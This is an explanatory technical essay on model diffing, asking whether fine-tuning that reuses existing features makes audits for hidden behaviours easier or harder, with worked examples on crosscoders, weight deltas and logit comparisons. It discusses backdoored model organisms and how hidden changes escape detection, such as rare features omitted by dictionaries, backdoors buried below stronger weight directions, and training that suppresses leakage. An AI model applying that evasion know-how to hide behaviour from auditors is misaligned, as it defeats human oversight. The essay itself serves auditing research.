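# Does fine-tuning that reweights existing features make model-comparison audits easier or harder?

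## Fine-tuning as reweighting, and what an audit compares

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into a chat assistant, to improve it at some task, or to change its tone. It usually takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. It can also give a model behaviors that nobody intended or that somebody added on purpose, so auditors want to know what a given round of fine-tuning did. One way to find out is to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, which researchers call model diffing.

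Since 2023, several studies of model internals have found that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it already had. This could make an audit easier or harder. If the change is small, the auditor has less to search than a whole model. But a change that reuses existing features may not stand out. Suppose a developer has trained a model to flatter its users. The base model's training data contained a lot of flattery, and the model had some internal way of representing it. The tuned model may simply use that representation, in which case an auditor looking for new features will find none.

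### The terms

The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under audit, and the tuned model is the result. The base model may already be a chat model. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) starts from Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model that follows instructions.

At each of its 26 layers, that model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of 1,152 numbers. These numbers are its activations. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a concept: if a model has a feature for refusal, its activations lie far along that direction when it is about to decline a request. Nobody can read features off directly. The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

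$$h(x) \approx \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is how strongly that entry fires. Nearly all the $z_i$ are zero on any one input. Each entry is called a latent. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trained a dictionary in which latent 401 responds most to words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unable". A latent is only an estimate of a feature, and it may match one feature, cover part of one, or mix several.

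In its final layer, the model computes logits, the scores it gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. If " Paris" has a logit of 18 after some prompt and " Lyon" has 11, the gap of 7 makes " Paris" about 1,100 times as likely.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding assistant might insert a security hole only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Researchers can score an auditing method only if they know what it should find, so they build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Kassem and colleagues, for example, use a Gemma model that gives hints about a secret word without revealing it. In an auditing game, one group makes such a model and another tries to discover what is wrong with it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*,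 describe a game with 52 hidden biases in which some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

### Three forms of reweighting

Reweighting is a change in when, how strongly or with what effect a model uses features it already had. (The word has another use. *Neural Thickets* (2026) applies it to outputs, where post-training shifts probability among behaviours that the pretrained model could already produce. That can happen with or without new features inside, so the two senses are worth keeping apart.)

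Fine-tuning can make a feature fire in new contexts, leaving $d_i$ unchanged but changing $z_i(x)$ for some inputs. The best evidence for this comes from "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild such models by steering their base models. As the base model wrote, the researchers looked for points where the thinking model would have picked a different next token. There, they used an SAE on the thinking model's activations to identify which of 5 to 15 reasoning behaviours, such as checking a result, was due. They then steered the base model towards that behaviour by adding a matching direction to its activations. For four models trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good attempts of its own, this hybrid recovered about 76%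 of the gap in mathematics scores between base and thinking model, while steering only some 5 to 12% of tokens. The base models could already do the reasoning steps, but largely failed to use them at the right time.

A feature can also keep firing as before while the rest of the model responds to it differently. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied backtracking, where a model breaks off a line of reasoning ("Wait...") and tries another. From the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, they computed a direction associated with the sentence just before a backtrack. Adding this direction to the activations of a reasoning model built on that base made the reasoning model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's activations did not have this effect. The direction computed from the reasoning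 model didn't make the base model backtrack more either, although the two directions were close (a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical). So the base model already had the direction, and fine-tuning made the model respond to it by backtracking. This result covers one model and one part of a mechanism, since the direction is present through much ordinary text and backtracking sometimes happens without it.

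The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Ward's reasoning model was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example texts, here the written-out reasoning of a stronger model. Venhoff and colleagues tested four models trained this way, recovered only about 11% of the gap on average, and concluded that such training installs new mechanisms. But their hybrid can succeed only if some direction already produces the behaviour in the base model, so an old feature with a new effect would fail the test, as would a new feature. Part of the missing 89% may therefore be reweighting that their method cannot detect.

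The remaining form of reweighting changes how often two features occur together. In ordinary web text, plenty of harmful questions get an answer and plenty of harmless requests get turned down, so features for "harmful request" and "I cannot help" need not be closely associated. Chat training makes them occur together more often. Neither feature is new, and neither has to fire more often overall, so an auditor who compares latents one at a time could find the same directions and firing rates in both models and conclude that nothing had changed. The auditor could check pairs instead, but this takes a lot of computation because a dictionary of 32,768 latents, a common size, has over 500 million pairs.

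A more formal version of the split comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*. They approximate the probability that a model shows some behaviour on input $x$ as

$$p(x) \approx \sigma\big(\beta^\top [\,z(x) + \tau\,]\big), \qquad z(x) = U^\top \phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the internal representation, $U$ is a small set of directions in which the behaviour lives, $z(x)$ is the position of the input within those directions, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. The readout $\beta$ and threshold $\tau$ fix how position turns into behaviour. If training moves $U$, they speak of rewriting. If $U$ stays put and training shifts the spread of positions, or alters $\beta$ or $\tau$, they speak of reweighting. New contexts and new pairings both show up as shifted positions, and a new effect shows up in the readout.

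### Where the premise comes from

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran the first careful mechanistic test of the idea that fine-tuning leaves old abilities intact, in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used models small and artificial enough that they knew what each could do. In the main experiment, they trained a small transformer on strings from an invented grammar and taught it, among other things, to count how often a given letter occurs. Then they fine-tuned it to count only the letter *b*. In some runs, they constructed the fine-tuning data so that every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model with little practice at counting *b* could then answer correctly every time by counting *a*, which it knew how to do, and adding one.

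The models seem to have learned this. Those with little earlier practice on b did well only on strings that kept the rigged pattern. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons from models tuned at a low learning rate restored their ability to count a's and lowered their performance on the new task. A linear probe, a simple readout trained on the activations, could still recover the number of a's when the model no longer reported it. Jain and colleagues call the thin added part a "wrapper" around an intact capability.

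They also trained the tuned models to count "a" again. When the old ability was directly relevant to the new task, accuracy returned within about 100 to 1,000 training steps, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in the other direction. When only the rigged shortcut connected the two, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had started out counting "b" needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

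The same group then tested something closer to ordinary language, using models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop producing plot twists, then trained the twists back in. Two of the tuned models were producing twists in 12% of stories before retraining, and in 56% and 44% after 30 steps of it. A control model that had never seen twists in its original training also started at 12% but reached 31%. The difference is real but not huge, and the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The counting experiments are stronger evidence, but they only cover counting letters. Their results also depend on gentle training. When the learning rate was higher and only the shortcut linked the tasks, the probes found less of the old ability left.

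Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking in Llama-7B, a full-sized language model of the time. In this task, the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". To find which parts of the model do this, they replaced the signals along particular paths in the network with signals from an unrelated prompt and measured where the correct answer became less likely. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). When they kept those heads and blanked out all the others, the model matched the full model's accuracy of 66%.

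They then took the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B and measured how much of each model's performance the circuit could reproduce alone.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | 72 heads alone | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA adapter | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
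| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. The heads also kept their roles after fine-tuning, but the circuit performed them better. One group of heads looks up the object after other heads have located it. Copying that group's outputs from an arithmetic-tuned model into Llama-7B raised the base model's performance to the tuned model's level.

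The circuit also grew during fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search on the two arithmetic-tuned models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. Fine-tuning cannot add heads to a network, so the extra hundred or so must have been there before, doing something else or contributing little to this task. This could be called reweighting on a larger scale, but an auditor who had studied only the base circuit would have missed them. Prakash and colleagues note that their study covers one task and three fine-tuned models. None of the three models had a behaviour that anyone was trying to hide.

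Later work mostly agrees, but suggests that the training method matters more. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mechanistic studies and finds that they mostly report reuse of existing circuitry, though the evidence for RL is less settled. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of two behaviours, repeating itself and agreeing with the user's stated views. They compared SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and measured the overlap between the directions $U$ before and after training, where 1 means no movement and 0 means a right angle. The average overlap was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT, which suggests that SFT changes the directions substantially. Many model organisms are made by SFT on documents or conversations that show the behaviour,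 so we can't take for granted that their training reweighted existing features.

### Easier or harder

The optimistic expectation rests on how little computing power fine-tuning needs. Kocher and colleagues note that it uses only a small fraction of what pretraining does, and hypothesise that the changes it makes are subtle and "mostly reweight or refocus existing behaviors". They take this as a reason to study the difference between two models instead of one model in isolation. The research post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* similarly argues that because fine-tuning uses less computing power and makes more targeted changes, the modifications should be more tractable than the full model. It adds that many worrying behaviours, including sycophancy and deception, emerge during fine-tuning. A footnote grants that base models can probably show these behaviours too, and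 that fine-tuning likely changes how often they occur and what triggers them. The post expects diffing to catch these changes, which are a form of reweighting.

That fine-tuning uses little compute does imply a fairly small change, but a small change isn't necessarily easy to see. The pessimists' argument is about the tools used to detect the change.

Reused features are hard to classify with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on two models at once. A crosscoder sorts its latents into those that serve both models and those that serve only one. A concept that both models have, but that fires at different times in each, fits neither group well. Training can end up giving it two separate entries that each look exclusive to one model, so the auditor sees an old concept as new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, adds that a feature's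 direction can rotate during fine-tuning and that current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from an added one. It recommends treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis. An audit can also make the opposite error and miss reused features. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* notes that an SAE trained on the chat model alone will, by design, have trouble detecting latents that the chat model reuses in new contexts. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) conclude that following how existing features drift may explain more than searching for new ones.

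Faint features cause a different problem, which Kassem and colleagues describe for narrow fine-tuning (training on one small topic). A crosscoder can have only a limited number of latents active at once, and training favours those that most reduce the error in reconstructing the activations. Features common to both models are frequent and strong, so capturing them reduces the error most. The features that carry the new behaviour are rare and weak, so the dictionary tends to omit them, however much they affect what the model does. Kassem and colleagues do not dispute that fine-tuning mainly modulates existing circuits. They cite the same literature as the optimists, and their remedy is a crosscoder with an extra training term for the difference between the models.

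Some of the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version can come from the random seed. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with the same recipe and different seeds, and recorded which latents at one layer fire together with which latents at a later one. They kept the 10,000 strongest links and measured the distance between two models as the share of their combined links that they did not have in common. This distance was about 0.06 between the base and an SFT model, and 0.034 to 0.038 between two SFT runs. For DPO, the distance from the base after 29 steps was 0.032 to 0.036, barely larger than the 0.030 to 0.033 between reruns. The experiment covers short training runs on one small dataset, and a changed link does not necessarily mean a changed mechanism. Still, the results limit the optimistic argument, because the gentler the fine-tuning, the closer the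 difference from the base comes to what a new random seed would produce.

The two camps largely agree on the size of the change but disagree about whether a given tool can detect a small change. The answer depends a good deal on what the tool compares.

### Weights, activations and outputs

To compare weights, an auditor subtracts one model's parameters from the other's, or swaps parts between them. Both methods require full copies of the two models and a shared architecture, which in practice means openly released weights or the developer's cooperation. Subtraction needs no test inputs, and the resulting weight delta contains everything the fine-tuning did, including any response to a trigger the auditor would never think to try. But the delta is billions of unlabelled numbers, and the results of swapping are easier to interpret. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports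 replacing the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model one by one with those of its chat version. Halfway through, the mixed model already followed instructions. When asked who had trained it, it answered at early stages that it was ChatGPT, by OpenAI, and named Google only after layer 20 to 25.

Comparing activations means running both models on the same text and recording the values each computes internally. This requires much the same access as comparing weights, but the auditor must also choose the text. If that text never triggers a backdoor, the recordings may show no trace of it. Averaging the activation delta over some random web text takes little compute. Training dictionaries takes far more, and Kassem and colleagues train each of theirs on roughly 200 million tokens.

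Comparing outputs requires the least access to the models. The method of Kocher and colleagues needs only both models' next-token logits and a shared tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens), so an outside auditor could in principle apply it through a provider's programming interface. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls for diffing tools of this sort because the weights of many leading models are closed. The auditor still needs access to the base model, which a company that sells access to the tuned model may never have offered. Providers may also return only the generated text, without logits. Sampling is then very unlikely to reveal that a token's probability has risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand, although the logits would differ by more than four and a half.

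## One changed weight seen through four kinds of comparison

This section uses an invented example with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. A base model has a feature, A, that represents "the user works for the developer". Its strength is 1 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on all the others. A weight matrix reads A and writes to the next layer along a direction that represents praise. Each unit written along that direction adds 1 to the logit of a word of praise, such as " brilliant". In the base model, A adds 0.1 to that logit. After fine-tuning it adds 2.0, and nothing else changes. As a result, the tuned model flatters the developer's staff and treats everyone else as before.

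This change gives an old feature a new effect, and such changes seem to be common. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked the circuits for several tasks during fine-tuning. On three mathematical tasks, the connections between a circuit's parts changed two to three times as much as the parts themselves.

### Activations at two layers

At A's own layer, the two models have identical activations on any text, because the change comes further on. A crosscoder trained there has nothing to tell them apart. The usual test for exclusive latents, which Kassem and colleagues also use, compares the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors:

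$$R = \frac{\|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{tuned}}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means that the latent is shared, and a value near 0 means that only the tuned model uses it. Here every latent scores 0.5, including any latent for A. An auditor could correctly conclude from this that nothing changed at this layer, but the model did change elsewhere.

One layer later, the activations differ by 1.9 along the praise direction whenever A is active. If a crosscoder gives this effect its own latent, the decoder lengths are 0.1 and 2.0, and $R$ is about 0.05. The reweighting, which was invisible one layer earlier, now looks like a new feature. Transformers also carry earlier features forward, so the latent might instead combine A with its effect. Then the lengths are about 1.0 and 2.2, and $R$ is 0.31, which fits neither label. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026)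 calls this test noisy and proposes a dictionary of the changes in what each layer computes, so that every entry represents a change made by fine-tuning.

More likely, though, the crosscoder has no latent for the effect at all, since such dictionaries tend to omit rare features. Leaving this difference out adds very little to the mean squared error:

$$1.9^2 \times \tfrac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 0.00036$$

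Leaving out a feature that has strength 1 on one token in ten adds 0.1 to the error, about 277 times as much. A dictionary with few slots will use them for features like that one.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the general rule. If features are equally strong and do not overlap, the best dictionary with $N$ latents holds the $N$ most frequent features. A's new effect is stronger than 1, so it has the same priority as a strength-1 feature that appears on one token in about 2,800. A large enough dictionary should therefore include it.

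But a dictionary may use its extra latents on features it already covers. Some features vary along a curve or surface, and dividing them into ever finer pieces can keep lowering the dictionary's error. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, where the most common feature was of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. Rare features also take longer to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average training signal for a feature's direction is proportional to the feature's frequency, so for the same error, A's signal is a thousandth of the common feature's.

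### The weight delta

Subtracting the base model's matrix from the tuned model's gives

$$\Delta W = 1.9\, u v^\top$$

where $v$ is the direction of A, $u$ is the direction of praise, and both have length 1. The "one changed weight" is a single number only in terms of features. Each direction usually spreads over many coordinates, so most of the stored numbers in the matrix will have moved a little.

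This delta has rank one, meaning that it responds to a single input direction and writes along a single output direction. Any matrix is a sum of such pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), the input side $v_i$ of each piece is a pattern in what the matrix reads, the output side $u_i$ is what the matrix writes when that pattern is present, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the gain. The example has one singular value above zero, 1.9, which would be the same even if A never fired on any text the auditor had.

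Rank counts the pieces without regard to their size. Stable rank takes size into account:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The rank and stable rank are both 1 here. If rounding errors added a hundred more directions with singular values of 0.01, the rank would rise to 101, but the stable rank would rise only to 1.003. *Beyond Low-Rank Tuning* (2025) describes stable rank as a smoothed version of rank. Stable rank never exceeds the rank, and small changes in the matrix barely affect it.

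Real deltas are messier. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on instructions and found that the strongest direction held on average 4.2% of a delta's energy (the sum of the squared singular values), compared with 0.6% in random matrices of the same shapes. So fine-tuning leaves a few strong directions, but most of the energy lies in a long tail of weaker ones. The stable rank is also a poor guide to what the model learned. It was nearly the same after DPO on real preferences as after DPO with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of the pairs.

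Rank-one changes can matter, at least when many are combined. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) added a rank-one change to each of 448 matrices in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained these changes on written-out reasoning. Together, they recovered 73 to 90% of what full fine-tuning gained on three reasoning benchmarks.

The auditor in the example still has to interpret the direction. Its input side reads as "the user works for the developer", which is harmless for a model to represent, and its output side reads as praise, which ordinary chat training might also encourage. The direction looks suspicious only when both sides are read together, and real auditors rarely see both. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, the matrices in a transformer layer either read from the stream of activations that passes between layers or write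 to it, and only the side that lies in that stream translates into words. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), earlier work found that matrices on the input side could be read in this way and those on the output side could not. If that held here, the auditor would see only the harmless input side. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues recovered telling words from the output side of most of their backdoored models, so the pattern doesn't always hold. Many directions also have no clear reading. An AI model that judged the 448 rank-one directions in the Qwen experiment found that only 22% clearly stood for one thing.

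### Outputs

When A is active, the logit for praise is 1.9 higher than in the base model, which multiplies the odds of praise by $e^{1.9}$, or about 6.7. If praise had a 2% chance in the base model, it now has a 12% chance. When A is inactive, the two models give exactly the same probabilities.

An auditor who thinks of posing as one of the developer's employees will probably notice the change, but one who uses random text will notice it only if the text happens to activate A. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a version of Diff Mining, Kocher and colleagues' output comparison, that read the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. A would be active at about three of those 30,000 positions. Three are enough in this example because no other logit changes. In a real pair of models, nearly every logit changes a little, so the effect at three positions would be easy to miss.

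### Adding leakage

Suppose fine-tuning also adds 0.2 to the praise logit on every token. The odds of praise then rise by 22% everywhere, so the change is visible even on random text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* amplifies the logit delta. Multiplying the delta by six turns 0.2 into 1.2, which more than triples the odds. Without this leakage, amplification has no effect wherever A is inactive, because the logit delta there is zero.

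The leakage now contributes 0.2 to the average activation delta over random text, about a thousand times the hidden behaviour's 0.00019. An auditor who finds praise in that average has found the leakage and must still work out whom the model singles out. The leakage barely changes the weight delta. If it comes from a separate direction that always has strength 1, the weight delta still has rank one, and its singular value rises from 1.90 to 1.91.

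Leakage of this sort is common in model organisms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged activation deltas over the first five tokens of random web text for 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. An AI agent that saw readouts of these averages and could send the models five prompts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent with fifty prompts and no readouts. They attribute this to the training examples all sharing a topic, which lets a model reduce its error by making that topic more likely in every context.

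In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found something similar in LoRA adapters trained on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the vectors each adapter added to the activations on a training example and on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For most tasks, these vectors lay almost along the same line for both texts.

An audit can't count on finding such a trace. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training left little or none, and that mixing in just one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces a good deal. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to leave little trace on ordinary prompts. Activation and output comparisons then mostly missed behaviours they had found before, while weight comparisons still worked. Other variants made the weight comparisons fail but didn't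 weaken the other two.

### Adding other changes

Fine-tuning rarely changes only one thing. If the original example, without leakage, also includes twenty ordinary changes to the same matrix, each with a singular value of 5 and its own separate directions, the hidden direction ranks twenty-first. It holds 0.7% of the delta's energy and raises the stable rank from 20 to 20.1. An auditor who reads the top four directions, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do, will miss it, and so will one who keeps only the strongest direction, as *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* does.

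The hidden change is harder to find in the later layer's activations than in the weights. If each ordinary change comes from a feature with strength 1 on one token in a hundred, it adds 0.25 to the mean squared difference between the models, nearly 700 times as much as the hidden change. In the weights, where a feature's frequency doesn't matter, each ordinary change has only about seven times the hidden one's energy. The auditor could read further down the list of directions, but taking 21 from each of the 168 matrices Altaf measured in the small Qwen model would give 3,528 to check. There would also be no obvious reason to stop at the twenty-first, because in thirteen pairs of released models, the deltas had tens to hundreds of directions stronger than anything in a random matrix of the same size.

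It is unclear how often real hidden behaviours rank this low. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their models on data containing 20 to 50% backdoor examples. They warn that a large legitimate fine-tune could push a backdoor below the top directions, but they did not test this. *ProjLens* (2026) studied real backdoors in a projector, the component that passes image information to a language model, and found no dominant singular value in the weight delta, so the hidden change did not stand out. The parameters that mattered most to the backdoor did have a low-rank structure, but an auditor would first have to know which ones they were.

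A's new effect is 1.9 in all of these variations. Whether the auditor sees it depends on which layer or object the comparison covers, whether the behaviour leaks, and what else the fine-tuning did.

### What the example leaves out

The features in this example do not overlap, but real models represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Suppose a common feature B, "the user mentions a job", has a direction whose cosine similarity with A's is 0.1. Whenever B has strength 1, the changed matrix adds 0.19 to the praise logit. This is almost the same as the leakage assumed above, but it appears only where B is active and did not have to be trained in. Overlap may therefore help the auditor, although negative overlaps can cancel positive ones. It also makes the input side harder to interpret, because the direction now partly matches several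 features.

In the example, praise also goes straight to the output. In a real model, later layers rotate, amplify and mix what they receive, in ways that depend on the prompt. A change of 1.9 in one layer could end up larger, smaller or attached to another word. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied a backdoored model that mentions whales when its trigger appears. When they translated the delta's strongest output directions into words as if no layers followed, the highest-ranked whale-related word came 28th. A simple correction for the average effect of the later layers lowered it to 43rd, while a more refined correction raised it to first.

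Finally, the auditor in the example has the right base model and can subtract its weights exactly, which isn't always true in practice. Altaf found that one public checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, did not resemble the main released version of its supposed base. The difference between the two still had almost the same stable rank as a genuine fine-tuning delta, so the mismatch would have been easy to miss. Developers also usually release weights at reduced precision, and the rounding can obscure the small changes made by a gentle fine-tune. In the same model, only 13% of the delta's directions in the DPO stage and 3% in the RL stage were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

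## Gemma 2 chat models: reused features that crosscoders report as new

Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024, partly to list what fine-tuning adds to a model. When another group applied the original design to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, 3,176 latents seemed to exist only in the chat model, but about two thirds of them represented something the base model also had. Later designs produce far fewer of these errors, but they still don't reliably distinguish a new feature from an old one that fires in new contexts.

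### One list of strengths, two decoders

A crosscoder learns from pairs of activations, $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$, which the two models produce at the same layer and token of the same text. An encoder turns the pair into a single list of latent strengths:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

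The $e_j$ and $b_j$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from this one list (each also adds a constant, left out here):

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

So each latent has one strength on any given token, but two decoder vectors. If it helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base vector should shrink to nothing. To measure this, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the relative decoder norm:

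$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

$\Delta$ runs in the opposite direction to the ratio $R$ in the last section. It is 1 when only the chat model uses the latent, 0 when only the base model does, and 0.5 when the latent's two vectors are equally long. They call a latent chat-only if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, which means its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

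Crosscoders represent reused features awkwardly because both models share a single list of latent strengths, so a latent cannot be strong for one model and absent for the other on the same token. If the chat model uses an old refusal feature on a token where the base model does not, the crosscoder has to spread the concept over several latents. How it does this depends on the rule that keeps the list sparse.

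### Two artefacts of the L1 penalty

The original design keeps the list sparse with an L1 penalty, a charge proportional to each latent's strength and the lengths of its vectors. For each token, training tries to minimise

$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \tilde h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \tilde h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

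The penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors, $a + b$, so shortening either one by a given amount reduces the penalty equally, all the way down to zero. If the penalty instead used the length of the concatenated vectors, $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, shortening an already short vector would barely reduce it while the other vector was long. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that exclusive latents appear only when the lengths are added separately. But the same pressure to shorten vectors also creates exclusive latents where there should be none.

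Minder and colleagues call the simpler of the two errors complete shrinkage. For example, a concept might contribute 0.5 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's, with $\lambda$ set to 0.6. For a latent of strength 1, the solution that minimizes the loss subtracts $\lambda/2$, or 0.3, from each contribution. This leaves the chat vector with a length of 0.2 and the base vector with a length of zero. $\Delta$ is then 1 instead of 0.7, so a concept that the base model uses at 60% of the chat model's strength looks new.

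The other error, latent decoupling, comes directly from reuse. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction, with length 1, but use it on overlapping but different sets of tokens. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for the overlap, a base-only latent for tokens where only the base model uses the concept, and a chat-only latent for tokens where only the chat model does. But two latents can give the same reconstruction, one covering every token where the base model uses the concept and the other covering every token where the chat model does. On a token in the overlap, the sparsity penalty is $\lambda(1+1)$ for the shared latent and $\lambda(1+0) + \lambda(0+1)$ for the two exclusive latents, which is the same. The inaccurate solution also uses fewer latents. Even if the two models used the concept on exactly the same tokens, so that nothing had changed, a pair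 of "exclusive" latents would have no higher penalty than one shared latent.

In the Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired strongly in mostly different contexts, and in some they almost never fired together. The pairs that almost never fired together are good examples of reweighting, since the two models seem to encode a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

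### The test that exposed them

To find out how many chat-only latents were false, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a latent's strengths and its chat vector, and finds the multiplier that makes them fit the base model's activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

The same fit to the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ measures how far the base model shares the latent. The ratio is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. In the simple case where a concept is either fully present or absent, $\nu_j$ is the fraction of the latent's firings on which the concept is also present in the base model.

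A high ratio can come from either error, so they also split the base model's activations into the part the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. If the concept appears in the missed part, the penalty has shrunk a useful vector to zero. If it appears in the rebuilt part, other latents have supplied it, which indicates decoupling.

They trained their crosscoders at layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers, on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat, with 73,728 latents. They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of tokens, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not penalize vector length, so nothing forces a useful base vector to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because on a token in the overlap a shared latent counts once toward the limit, while a pair of exclusive latents counts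 twice.

The table shows the results for Gemma and four other pairs of models. A latent counts as false here if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
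| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model before and after more RL | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

The last two rows are closest to an ordinary audit, where someone has trained a finished model further. In both, nearly all the features the L1 crosscoder reported as new already existed in the original model, and the BatchTopK crosscoder reported no new features. Those zeros don't prove that the fine-tunes only reused features, because a dictionary may leave out features that are too rare or too weak. Latent scaling did find a few candidates that the length test had missed. With a cutoff of 0.4, it identified 55 latents specific to the fine-tune in the BatchTopK dictionary for the medical model and 2 in the one for the reasoning model.

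### The latents that survived

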